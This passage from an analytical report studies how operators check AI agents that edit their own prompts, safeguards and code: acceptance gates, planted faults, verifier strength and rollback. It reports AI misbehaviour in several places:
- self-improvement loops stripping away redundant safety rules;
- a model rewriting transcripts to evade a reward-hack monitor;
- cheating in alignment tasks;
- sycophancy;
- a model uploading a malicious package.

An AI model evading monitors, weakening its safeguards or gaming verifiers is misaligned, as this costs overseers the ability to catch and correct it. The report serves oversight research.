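A third option is to have the agent explain each change. Writing the explanation takes almost no effort, but checking it takes time, and a fluent explanation may make a bad change more persuasive. Reviewers surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said that AI-written code often looks right when it isn't, and that its accompanying explanations also need checking. One complained that there is "no author intent to appeal to" when something looks wrong.

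It may be better to have the reviewer write the explanation. If the airline's manager had to describe in two sentences when the new prompt would pay a refund, they might notice that it pays whenever the customer says the flight was cancelled. At five minutes per change, this would add nearly 17 hours of work on a day with 200 changes, so it is practical only when there are few changes. The two developers who questioned the AI until they understood its code did very well on their quiz, but two people are not much evidence, and the quiz didn't test whether they could catch a bad change.

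Rotating reviewers could limit fatigue and spread knowledge of the system, but newcomers would understand it less well, at least at first. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues would allow a team two months to rebuild its understanding after an expert leaves, so a laboratory that rotated people every few weeks might never have a reviewer who knew the code. Rotating reviewers within a day, for instance after every 50 requests, avoids some of this loss of understanding if they all already know the system. This is untested, and it would not correct a blind spot that all the reviewers share.

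Whichever of these an operator chooses, it can measure the result by planting faults. Each week the airline could slip one bad sentence among the agent's proposals, record whether the manager approves it, and block it from going live either way. An operator that has never run such a test doesn't know its reviewers' d. The test would also measure how long a fault goes unnoticed, which Thomas Cao of Tufts University, quoted in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, considers a better measure of human oversight than charts of AI progress. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related proposal for laboratories to direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the usual oversight catches it. Preparing realistic faults takes time and skill, and a good score on planted faults may not carry over to kinds nobody thought to plant.

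## Can automatic tests take the person's place?

Fatigue doesn't affect automatic tests, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But Anthropic built that classifier to recognise danger, whereas an acceptance gate usually checks only whether a score went up.

### How a gate compares two versions

Researchers call a gate greedy if it keeps any new version that gets more tasks in a batch right than the old one did, as the airline's gate does. The airline's new prompt raised the score from 150 to 161, which it could have done by fixing 11 conversations and breaking none, or by fixing 31 and breaking 20. The total would be the same either way, but in the second case the new prompt would fail 13% of the conversations that the old one handled correctly.

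*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that uses a paired test, which compares the versions task by task. The gate excludes tasks where both versions succeed or both fail, since these don't show which is better. For the rest, it calculates how often a record at least as good would occur by chance if the versions were equally good and each task were a coin flip. Five wins and three losses, or better, would occur 36% of the time, so the gate rejects the change. Eight wins and no losses would occur once in 256 times, so it accepts. The airline's 11 wins to none would pass easily, while 31 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time and fail the usual 5% threshold.

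Wang and colleagues tested their gate on agents that edit their own instruction files, using four models and five benchmarks. With the greedy rule, accepted edits broke up to 45.6% of the tasks an agent could already do. Their gate, which can also cap losses and count them more heavily than wins, lowered that rate in 19 of 20 settings, often to zero. Final scores were higher in all 20, by 8.7 points on average.

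Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, got a less encouraging result. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, and checked the results on 600 tasks that the loop never used for selection. None of the stricter rules they tested beat the greedy gate over whole runs, although only 4% to 39% of proposals after the first round were improvements. This is possibly because a version accepted by luck has an inflated score that later candidates must beat, which makes even a greedy gate harder to pass. The two studies used different models, tasks and rules, so it's hard to say which result would hold for the airline.

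Hu and Tang also measured how much too high a loop's own score can be. Whoever picks the best of several noisy results tends to pick a lucky one. When a greedy loop kept reusing the same tasks, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. An operator can remove the average error by scoring the first and current versions on 64 tasks that the loop has never used for selection, though any single estimate will still be off by about 6 points.

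### The clinic where 95% accuracy meant nothing

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital found a different problem, a failure that barely showed up in the usual score. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes Pythia, a system of agents that rewrites its own prompt for reading doctors' notes. Pythia starts with only the name of a symptom and has seven rounds to get better at finding the patients who have it. Clinicians had already labelled 400 notes. Pythia used half to improve its prompt, and the researchers kept the other half to check the results.

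They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the system finds most of the real cases and is right about most of the notes it flags. By the last round, Pythia had become worse at finding each of the three symptoms.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 | F1, experts' word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
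| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

For brain fog, the share of real cases that Pythia found swung between all and none. In rounds 3 and 6 it found none, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97%, so anyone watching accuracy alone would have thought the system was doing well. Accuracy stayed high because only about six of the 200 checking notes mentioned brain fog, and a prompt that always answered "no" would be right on about 194 of them.

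A better measure is necessary here, but it wasn't enough for Pythia, which already tracked missed cases and false alarms separately, worked on whichever was below target, and went back to the previous prompt when F1 fell. It had only about six cases to learn from, so a single note changed the share of cases found by about 17 percentage points. Pythia tightened the prompt to avoid false alarms, missed real cases, and then loosened the prompt too far.

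Cagan and colleagues tried two corrections. The first was a guiding agent that stepped in when results stopped improving and prompted Pythia to try another direction. For brain fog, the result had an F1 of 0.47 on the notes used for improvement and zero on the notes kept for checking. The second was a selector agent, which let all seven rounds finish and then chose the version with the best F1 on the improvement notes. This prevented the collapse, and the chosen versions beat the experts' word lists on two of the three symptoms.

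Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a plain-language account by the same group, concludes that it is better to let a chaotic process run and pick the best outcome than to steer it. However, the selector chose the first-round version for all three symptoms, so it worked by discarding everything the loop had done in the other six rounds. That is a good reason to keep old versions and compare them all at the end, but it gives little reason to run this loop. The selector also missed a better prompt for brain fog, the second-round version, which would have scored 0.44 on the checking notes.

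### Safeguards that cover for each other

Even a careful gate with a good measure of harm can miss a loss of protection if several safeguards prevent the same harm. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied an assistant that keeps notes of login details for several apps. In some tasks, the note for the app it needs contains another user's working password. Four written rules are meant to stop the assistant from using it:

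- Every note names the user it belongs to.
- The assistant may use a noted password only if it matches the requester's own.
- After logging in, it must check that the account is the requester's.
- It must never act on another person's account.

If a loop deletes one rule while another still prevents the harm, the tests show almost no change. This is what So and colleagues call a masked deletion. It reduces the margin, which is the smallest number of further safeguards that must fail for harm to appear. They define harm as misuse in more than 5% of the tasks that contain a trap. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study, either of the first two rules alone kept the assistant safe, so the full set had a margin of 2. A harness with only one of those rules is just as safe today but has a margin of 1.

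A small batch is very unlikely to reveal the difference. In most of the experiments a batch had 40 tasks, of which about four contained a trap. If the new version does harm in 5% of such tasks, which is the most a masked deletion allows, the chance that four tasks reveal any harm is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

The gate therefore misses the harm at least 81% of the time. It would need 32 trap tasks for an 80% chance of seeing harm at that rate. So and colleagues measured an even smaller increase from masked deletions, about 1.6%, which four tasks would reveal only 6% of the time.

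The researchers ran 411 loops with ten gate rules in two environments. They tested the password rules in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The second environment, OpsSim, simulates a computer operations service where the agent clears out old files and might delete one still in use. Its four safeguards include asking the owner before deleting anything. In 393 of the loops, each round included a proposal to delete one safeguard at random, which the gate either allowed or blocked. This is much harsher than ordinary use, but it shows clearly what a gate lets through.

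In AppWorld, a greedy gate left five of six harnesses unprotected after at most eight rounds, and four of those had no safeguards left. A paired test left none of six unprotected. The greedy gate was mostly responding to noise. It would have accepted an edit that changed nothing 36% of the time, because two runs of the same harness rarely get the same score. The paired test accepted only 4% of proposed deletions, but it also accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate.

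### Why a better test can delete more

A paired test protects safeguards only when they barely reduce the agent's performance. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps to finish each job, and following all four rules used up those steps. It completed 30% of the harmless jobs with the rules and 100% without them. Deleting a rule was therefore a real improvement, which a good test of improvement should accept. The paired gate left 7 of 12 harnesses unprotected, and the greedy gate left 11 of 12.

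In one version of So and colleagues' experiment, the owner sometimes failed to answer, so asking first lowered the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points. All six harnesses stayed protected with 20 tasks per batch but lost their protection with 40.

If the rule lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points, deleting it would win about three tasks out of 20 and lose none. Chance alone would produce three wins and no losses 12.5% of the time, so the gate rejects the deletion. With 40 tasks, the deletion would win about six, which chance would produce 1.6% of the time, so the gate accepts it. The larger test measures success more accurately, but it still measures only success. When the rule lowered the success rate by 8 points, one loop of six lost protection with 40-task batches and five of six lost it with 120-task batches, though the larger batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60.

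The obvious fix is to test for harm as well. So and colleagues tried three gates. The first rejected any new harm in the batch, and the second ran 120 extra harm tests on each new version. The third removed each remaining safeguard in turn and accepted a change only if the harness stayed safe every time. The table gives the AppWorld results for six loops of each kind. The last column gives misuse under Qwen3-30B, a weaker model than the one the loops ran on.

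| Gate | Left unprotected | Average final margin | Password misuse under a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, rejects new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, 120 extra harm tests | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, removes each safeguard in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The 120 extra tests kept every harness safe under the original model, but five of the six ended with a margin of 1. The lost margin mattered when the model changed. One loop had a gate that rejected new harm in the batch, and it accepted three deletions in a row because no new harm appeared there. Its final harness misused a password in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and in 57.5% with Qwen3-30B. The remaining rule required the assistant to match passwords, which DeepSeek did reliably. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner's name in each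 note, which the loop had deleted.

An operator might make such a switch to save money, or a provider might make it for them. But Qwen3-30B could complete only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this job. Two stronger models misused passwords in at most 5% of runs with the same harness. The 57.5% shows that safety with one model may not carry over to another, but it isn't an estimate of the effect of a typical upgrade.

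### Keeping the depth

So and colleagues found two remedies that preserved the overlap between safeguards. One was to freeze the safety text and let the loop edit everything else. In four loops where a model could freely rewrite the rest of the harness, freezing the safety text kept all the password rules and gave the highest success rate of any gate they tried with free rewriting. Misuse under Qwen3-30B was 1.9%. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six harnesses protected and lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points compared with the greedy gate.

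Freezing works only if someone knows which text matters. One loop added a tip, outside the frozen part, that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". GEPA, a publicly available program that improves prompts, also left every password rule unchanged in three runs, but in two of them it rewrote the notes to tell the assistant to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules. Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one harness and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 for the original. These numbers are small, but checking that the rules were still there would not have revealed the problem.

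The other remedy was the gate that removes each safeguard in turn. It protected every harness in both environments, but in three-step OpsSim it kept three rules that reduced success, a loss of 35 percentage points. It also checked whether rules were present, not how they were worded, and when a model could rewrite the text freely, all three loops with this gate weakened the password-matching rule.

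The researchers registered 177 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 couldn't be scored. Only 7 of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held, although most of the misses were in the expected direction. An early prediction that AppWorld safeguards would disappear because deleting them brought real gains did not replicate, and the researchers developed their noise-based explanation afterwards.

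Another failure suggests that the problem isn't limited to overlapping safeguards. If each safeguard prevented a different harm, So and colleagues expected a gate that rejected new harm in the batch to protect every harness. It failed to protect five of six, because four trap tasks rarely included the right kind of trap. In this case, with 120 harm tests per version, the gate rejected every harmful deletion. An operator with one safeguard per danger mainly needs more tests, while an operator with several for the same danger needs to test what happens when some of them fail.

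### A gate the loop cannot edit

A loop that can delete a safeguard might also delete the test for it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes software in which the loop cannot alter the rule for accepting changes. Developers write the tests for each new ability before they build it, and the software must pass all earlier tests again after every change. When the system proposes a change to its own policy, the proposal format allows only changes such as a new threshold or a newly blocked category. A proposal cannot refer to the tests, so it cannot change them even if it is based on false evidence.

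As in Yang's design, the software may make its policy stricter by itself, but a person has to approve any change that loosens it. Ordinary code determines whether a change is stricter or looser, regardless of how it is described in the proposal. In one demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59. This change counted as stricter because it leads to more notifications, so it went through automatically.

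A change to the system's abilities must meet five conditions to pass the gate. The new version must do strictly better on answers that something outside the model has checked, and it must pass hostile tests. At least some of the tests must be new, the loop must not be able to edit the criteria, and the operator must be able to undo the change in one step. Soni checked these rules against all 72 combinations of inputs in a simplified model of the gate. To rule out a checker that always reports success, Soni also built five broken gates, each violating one condition, and the checker rejected every one.

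In a run with a real model, accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. Soni designed and graded this single run, and acknowledges that self-grading is a basic limitation. The exhaustive checks cover small models of the control logic, not the behaviour of the language model.

Under Soni's rule, deleting a password safeguard would count as loosening, so a person would have to review it. That person would need to see more than the gate's score, because the deletion may look like an improvement by that score. The rule is also much easier to apply to a threshold than to prose. GEPA's new notes removed no rule, so software might not have classified them as looser. Stricter changes aren't always safer, either. If the airline's agent became stricter about refunds every week, it would eventually refuse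 refunds that customers were owed.

A rule can be wrong even if the loop can't change it. The Infinity Machine's agents could not edit its kernel, but the reversed score for sorting networks still passed all three checks.

### When the old version is the unsafe one

When a gate rejects a change, the old version keeps running, which is cautious only if the old version is safe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built hyperagents, examined what happens when it isn't. They had language models repeatedly revise small programs that decide whether an action is allowed, such as whether a user has consented to publishing something. Each program started out correct, and in most of the study the models were asked to make it run with fewer resources.

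A program can save money by recording that a user has permission and checking again only when the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed every test. The researchers then introduced a new kind of permission that someone else could withdraw without changing the token, and the cheaper programs kept acting after permission had been withdrawn. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 were now unsafe, while the original, slower program still worked correctly.

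New tests exposed the fault, but that didn't always stop the unsafe program from running. The researchers used parts of two existing self-improvement systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which choose programs from an archive according to their scores. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because its high score dated from before the change, even though the archive already contained a correct one. When the researchers rescored the archive with the current tests and let the search continue, none of the 48 histories ended with a program that those tests showed to be unsafe. Further tests with new combinations of events found three that were still unsafe.

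The airline could easily make this mistake. If it changed its refund policy in June, a prompt that scored 161 in May might still rank first in July.

In another experiment, the rules stayed the same, but the current program was already faulty. The models proposed two repairs for each of 42 faulty programs. Both repairs failed the tests for six programs with GPT and eight with Claude Sonnet. A gate that keeps the old version after rejecting the alternatives left all of these faulty programs running, while one that went back to the original program made all of them safe. A gate therefore needs separate rules for rejecting a bad repair and for stopping a bad program.

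The choice of which program to revise also mattered. A second set of models started from the same 42 faulty programs and worked for six rounds. Fourteen programs were still unsafe when the models revised the faulty code, compared with one when they revised the original program. Most of the difference came from a single model, Qwen3 Coder, so the choice may matter less with stronger models.

In a larger set of trials, two approaches ended with fully correct programs that still cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. One ran the full set of tests on every change. The other could also return to an earlier program that passed the current tests, and paused if there was none. The programs were small, and the researchers had a correct original to return to and tests they assumed were right, but a frontier laboratory may have neither.

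### What is left for the person

A gate can take over comparing versions, which people do slowly and often badly. The airline's manager could not replay 200 conversations after every edit, let alone notice that a new prompt had fixed 31 and broken 20. For edits the airline can reverse, a paired test with up-to-date conversations is probably a better check than a manager's quick reading.

But someone still has to decide what the tests should contain. Suppose the manager spends an hour writing 11 conversations in which a customer lies about a cancelled flight. If a bad prompt made the AI pay such customers one time in five, these tests would have a 91% chance of catching it. They would also help to check every later proposal, whereas spending the hour reading one proposed sentence would protect only against that sentence.

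The gate has to reject any prompt that pays a liar, however much better it does elsewhere. If the airline simply added those 11 conversations to the other 200, a prompt that paid every liar but fixed 12 other conversations would still raise the total. The manager also has to revisit the tests whenever the refund policy or the underlying model changes, and occasionally check that the gate still catches known faults.

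Tests can measure how much each safeguard lowers the success rate and how much harm it prevents, but they can't determine how many finished jobs are worth one deleted file. That decision belongs to the operator, not the loop. In three-step OpsSim, for example, the full set of safeguards lowered the success rate by 70 percentage points. An operator might reasonably drop some of them and keep the rule about asking the owner.

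Laboratories have another reason to be cautious. Soni planted bad candidates, but none of these studies tested a capable model that was trying to get a harmful change past the gate. Clymer and colleagues worry about this kind of sabotage, and a model that knew what the tests contained could write a harmful change that passed them all.

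## Which changes can run unattended, and which need a signature?

A manager's review and an automatic test both miss faults, so an operator has to decide which changes can go live without the manager. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, base that decision on two measurements: how far the operator can trust the verifier and how easily it can undo a bad change. Wang and Qi work at Uniphore, whose platform repairs AI agents using records of the agents' own failures, so the company has an interest in a rule that lets at least some repairs go live without a person's approval.

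### Measuring the verifier

Wang and Qi define verifier strength, written σ, as the Matthews correlation between the verifier's verdicts and those of a reference the operator already trusts. σ is 1 when the verifier and the reference always agree, −1 when they always disagree, and 0 when the verifier's verdicts carry no information about the reference's.

They tested this on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent attempted 20 airline tasks four times each. A program provided the reference grades, mainly by checking whether the booking database ended up in the right state. A language model then judged the same 80 conversations.

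| | Program passes it | Program fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 30 | 4 |
| Judge fails it | 8 | 38 |

Let a be the correct passes, b the correct fails, c the false admits (bad work that the judge passed) and d the false rejects. Then

σ = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

= (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70

The judge agreed with the program on 68 of the 80 conversations, or 85%, but plain agreement can mislead, as accuracy did with Pythia's brain fog prompts. A judge that approved everything would agree on 38 of these 80 and still have a σ of 0. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, which counts as 0 by convention.)

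The 0.70 is also less certain than you would expect from 80 conversations. All four false admits came from one task that the judge got wrong every time, and the eight false rejects came from two tasks. When Wang and Qi accounted for this clustering, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.00.

They suggest a separate limit on false admits, since only those let a worse change through. To show with 95% confidence that a judge passes no more than 5% of bad work, an operator would need to test it on about 59 different failed tasks and see no false admits, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. The airline, with forty failed conversations a week, could collect that many in two weeks, though someone would have to confirm that each one was a failure.

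### Measuring the way back

Recoverability has three parts:

- **Re-approval (g)** is 0 if the operator kept the old version and can simply write it back. It is 1 if the old version is gone, so that someone has to create an undo and the verifier has to approve it.
- **Restoration fidelity (ρ)** is the share of a fixed set of tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as they had before the change.
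- **Blast radius (β)** is the share of tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live.

An agent's behavior varies between runs, so Wang and Qi also compared repeat runs of the unchanged agent. Its outcomes matched on 95% of the tasks they used to measure fidelity and differed on 8% of those they used to measure blast radius. Only results beyond these levels count as effects of a change.

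When g is 1, the verifier that has just approved a mistake also has to approve the repair.

### The rule

A change may go live without a signature only if

g = 0 and σ ≥ σ_min

where σ_min is a threshold that depends on how costly it is to admit a bad change. If the operator hasn't measured σ, or doesn't know whether it can restore the old version, the platform refuses the change. Wang and Qi sort their platform's changes like this:

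| | Old version kept (g = 0) | Old version gone (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier measured and strong enough** | Run unattended: edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills | Signature needed, however strong the verifier |
| **Verifier weak or unmeasured** | Signature needed: weight updates. Shipped disabled: a filter for training data | Signature needed: fine-tuning with no earlier copy kept |

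Weight updates are in the left-hand column because the platform keeps the previous adapter, a small set of extra weights, and can switch back to it. They need a signature because a language model judges them, and Wang and Qi found that such a judge can fail without anyone noticing. With a better verifier, weight updates could run unattended under the same rule. The data filter, which drops low-scoring examples before training, is off by default because the safe cut-off score differed between agents.

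The platform records a rejection when a change looked worse, and a separate refusal when it lacked what it needed to decide. Each refusal record lists what was missing. The airline's manager would come back from holiday to a list of waiting changes, with the reason each one is waiting.

A strong verifier and easy rollback can't substitute for each other. Even a strong verifier sometimes errs, and the error may be permanent if the old version is gone. Easy rollback doesn't make up for a worthless verifier, because someone or something has to notice that a change is bad before it can be undone.

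The table's weak point is that it sorts changes by how the operator undoes them, not by what they can do in the meantime. Wang and Qi have in mind repairs to faulty tool definitions. But if the airline's agent gave itself a tool that paid refunds directly, g would be 0 because the airline could delete the tool in a second, yet the money already paid out would still be gone. Wang and Qi acknowledge that an operator has to track such effects separately, at the point where the agent uses the tool.

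### The judge that kept answering 0.25

The platform's own gate shows why a verifier needs measuring. Before fine-tuning a model, the platform has a language model score the diversity of the training examples from 0 to 1. The score is supposed to rise with the range of starting tasks and fall when one task supplies most of the examples. When Wang and Qi raised the largest task's share from a third to 83%, the score in the deployed setup stayed at 0.250 in all 40 runs. It was also 0.250 when they deleted every mention of imbalance from the prompt.

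They call this silent gate collapse because the judge kept returning plausible scores and reported no error. It happened in 9 of the 37 configurations they tried. All nine used the production judge, the smallest of three models, but so did 33 of the 37 overall, so the count alone doesn't show that this model caused the collapse. Better evidence comes from a direct comparison on identical inputs, in which the two larger models responded to imbalance and the small one did not.

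The same small judge worked perfectly with a different agent when the examples came from three starting tasks, but its performance collapsed with four, five or eight. σ therefore applies only to the setup in which the operator measured it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) likewise found that weaker judges are highly sensitive to prompt wording.

Wang and Qi recommend two quick tests. One is to delete the property that the judge is meant to measure and see whether the score changes, which took them 40 calls. The other is to check that the judge's technical settings take effect. Three of their settings did not, including the required answer format, which the company's gateway removed from requests before passing them on. Stating the instruction numerically also helped. When the prompt said to score a set at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half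 of it, the judge did so in all 16 relevant settings.

A judge can pass the deletion test and still respond to the wrong things. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must also keep its verdict when only something irrelevant changes, such as the tone. They could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets for evaluating judges using only surface features. If the airline's reference were a set of human labels, a judge could get a respectable σ partly by favoring long answers, as people do.

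Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a fault of this kind. An error had given the reward code access to Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. Developers try not to reward a model for this reasoning, because a model that learns to make it look good may stop revealing what it intends.

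According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a few person-hours should have been enough to notice the fault. An engineer could have changed only the reasoning and checked whether the reward changed. Reading 100 random episodes would probably have worked too, since the chance that a fault affecting 8% of episodes appears in none of them is about 0.02%.

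### What a saved copy brings back

Wang and Qi's rollback experiment used prompt edits. When they restored the saved prompt, 95% of outcomes matched the original agent's, exactly the level of ordinary variation. This was expected because the restored prompt was identical, but it provides a baseline. They then hid the old prompt and had the software write an undo. Its three attempts matched the original on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for two runs of the original. The gate rejected all three, so a platform without the saved prompt could not have reversed the change. The three attempts were close rewrites of one another, so the result is evidence about only one kind of undo.

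Even a perfect restoration does not undo what happened while the change was live. Three accepted changes altered 24%, 28% and 24% of outcomes on 50 tasks, or about 17% on average after subtracting the 8% that vary even without a change. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average score barely moved. If the airline's prompt edits had a similar effect, about 170 of its 1,000 daily conversations would end differently, roughly half of them for the worse.

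In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in tests and that trial users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The rollout began on a Thursday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a quick remedy and started restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

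So g was 0 for a major weight update, yet the update stayed live for days because the verifiers had missed the fault. Requiring a signature would not have prevented the launch, since people had approved it. A test for flattery might have, and OpenAI has since added one.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter standard for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A new prompt in a sandbox can meet all three conditions, but it fails the third once it is live and customers act on its answers.

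Restoring an old copy can also erase later changes that should be kept. If the loop edits the airline's prompt on Monday and the manager adds a line about a strike on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's version removes both. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files, restoring the whole file erased any work someone had added since. Merging the versions preserved that work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

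Many agents lack a basic way to undo changes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for reversing outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still.

### How strong is strong enough?

Wang and Qi could not confirm that a weaker verifier chooses worse changes, though it seems obvious that it would. They took eight candidate prompts and randomly flipped some of the reference's verdicts to create verifiers of any strength they chose. With a perfect verifier, the loop lost nothing by definition. With verifier strength (σ) near 0, it chose prompts that scored 6.7 percentage points lower on average. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and it didn't appear in a second set of tasks, drawn from retail.

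The experiment was too small to settle the matter. It had 20 test tasks, and the researchers estimate it needed about 220. The candidates were also so similar that choosing one at random would have lost only 6.9 points.

They therefore set no value for σ_min. Losses began to rise at values between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on how many runs the gate averaged, and the judge's own interval of 0.36 to 1.00 contains that whole range. Classifying prompt edits as changes that can run unattended thus rests on a judgement about their platform rather than on the experiment's results.

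There is some reason to think that a fairly weak judge will do. Let J be the share of good work that a judge passes minus the share of bad work that it passes, a quantity called the Youden index. For Wang and Qi's judge, J is 30/38 − 4/42, or about 0.69. If its errors are random, then

pass rate the judge reports = share of bad work it passes + J × true pass rate

The airline's new prompt raised the true score from 150 to 161 out of 200. The score measured by this judge would rise, on average, from 123 to 131. The measured gain is smaller but still positive, and a larger test would make it easier to detect.

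Similar mathematics applies to reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights by rewarding answers that the verifier passes. Wang and Qi did not test weight updates. A common method compares each answer with the average for a group of attempts, which cancels the constant part of the formula and leaves the rest scaled by J (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that verifier errors mostly slow training when J is above zero, but that when J is zero or below, more computing makes the model stagnate or get worse.

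In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on unit tests was 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The score was still 0.869 when both error rates were 30%, and fell to 0.781 at 50%, where the verdict is random. Most of these figures come from single runs, and taking the best score in each run inflates them all. Even so, they suggest that a judge with a J of 0.69 could be good enough to train on, which weakens the case for always requiring a signature on weight updates.

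But real errors are rarely random, as with the judge that made the same mistake four times. If a judge always passes conversations in which the agent pays a liar, training on its verdicts will teach the agent to pay liars, whatever the judge's average J. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on weak but real test suites. Overall performance stayed within the researchers' preset margin, but close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted answers went to code with real bugs. A single figure such as σ or J doesn't show where the errors fall. Even a perfect judge of finished tasks wouldn't notice that an edit had removed a redundant safeguard.

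When the verifier is too weak, the rule leaves the decision to a person but doesn't require any measurement of how well that person verifies changes. Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would have a J of roughly 0.11 if they also refused 3% of harmless ones. The tasks are too different to compare that with the judge's 0.69, but it would be odd to require measurement for a judge and not for a manager.

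### When a change shapes the next model

Frontier laboratories save copies of their models throughout training, so in theory g is 0 for most of what they do. These copies do help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's account of a dataset meant to teach a model to admit bad behaviour. Because of a bug, the dataset also taught the model to behave badly. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before it had used the dataset, and the result became Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

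It's much harder to undo a change that has already influenced a successor model. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5.

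GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward. The model picked up the habit even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI resorted to telling it not to mention the creatures in the prompt for OpenAI's coding tool. Restoring an older model would not have fixed GPT-5.5. The goblins were harmless, but a dangerous habit could spread the same way. Anthropic also trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, and its risk update lists a model poisoning its successors' training data among the main dangers it assesses.

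Filtering the data may not stop this. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. A second model trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Nobody reading the text could have found the cause. Researchers dispute how far this applies to frontier training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such effects to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Filters also fail in simpler ways. Anthropic's filters for one set of unwanted transcripts were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

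The verifier is also a problem, because σ requires a trusted reference, and nobody has one for whether a frontier model is aligned. Laboratories can measure narrower things, such as how well a monitor detects reward hacks. Anthropic's training monitor reliably flagged about 90% of the reward hacks in the company's tests. When Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts that the monitor had caught, with up to 50 attempts at each and a view of the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard, since it does not train its models against the monitor.

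Wang and Qi consider only honest mistakes and explicitly exclude misaligned agents. That is reasonable for a customer-service platform, but a laboratory can't assume its agents make only honest mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude search for ways to fix alignment failures, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. A σ measured on honest mistakes could be far too high for a model that knows how the verifier works.

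Copies are a further difficulty because g covers only the versions the operator controls, not stolen weights or copies a model has made of itself. Other developers also train models on Claude's answers, so a change can spread without anyone taking the weights. Models can also affect other people's computers directly. Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. Restoring an earlier Claude would not remove such a package from a computer that had installed it.

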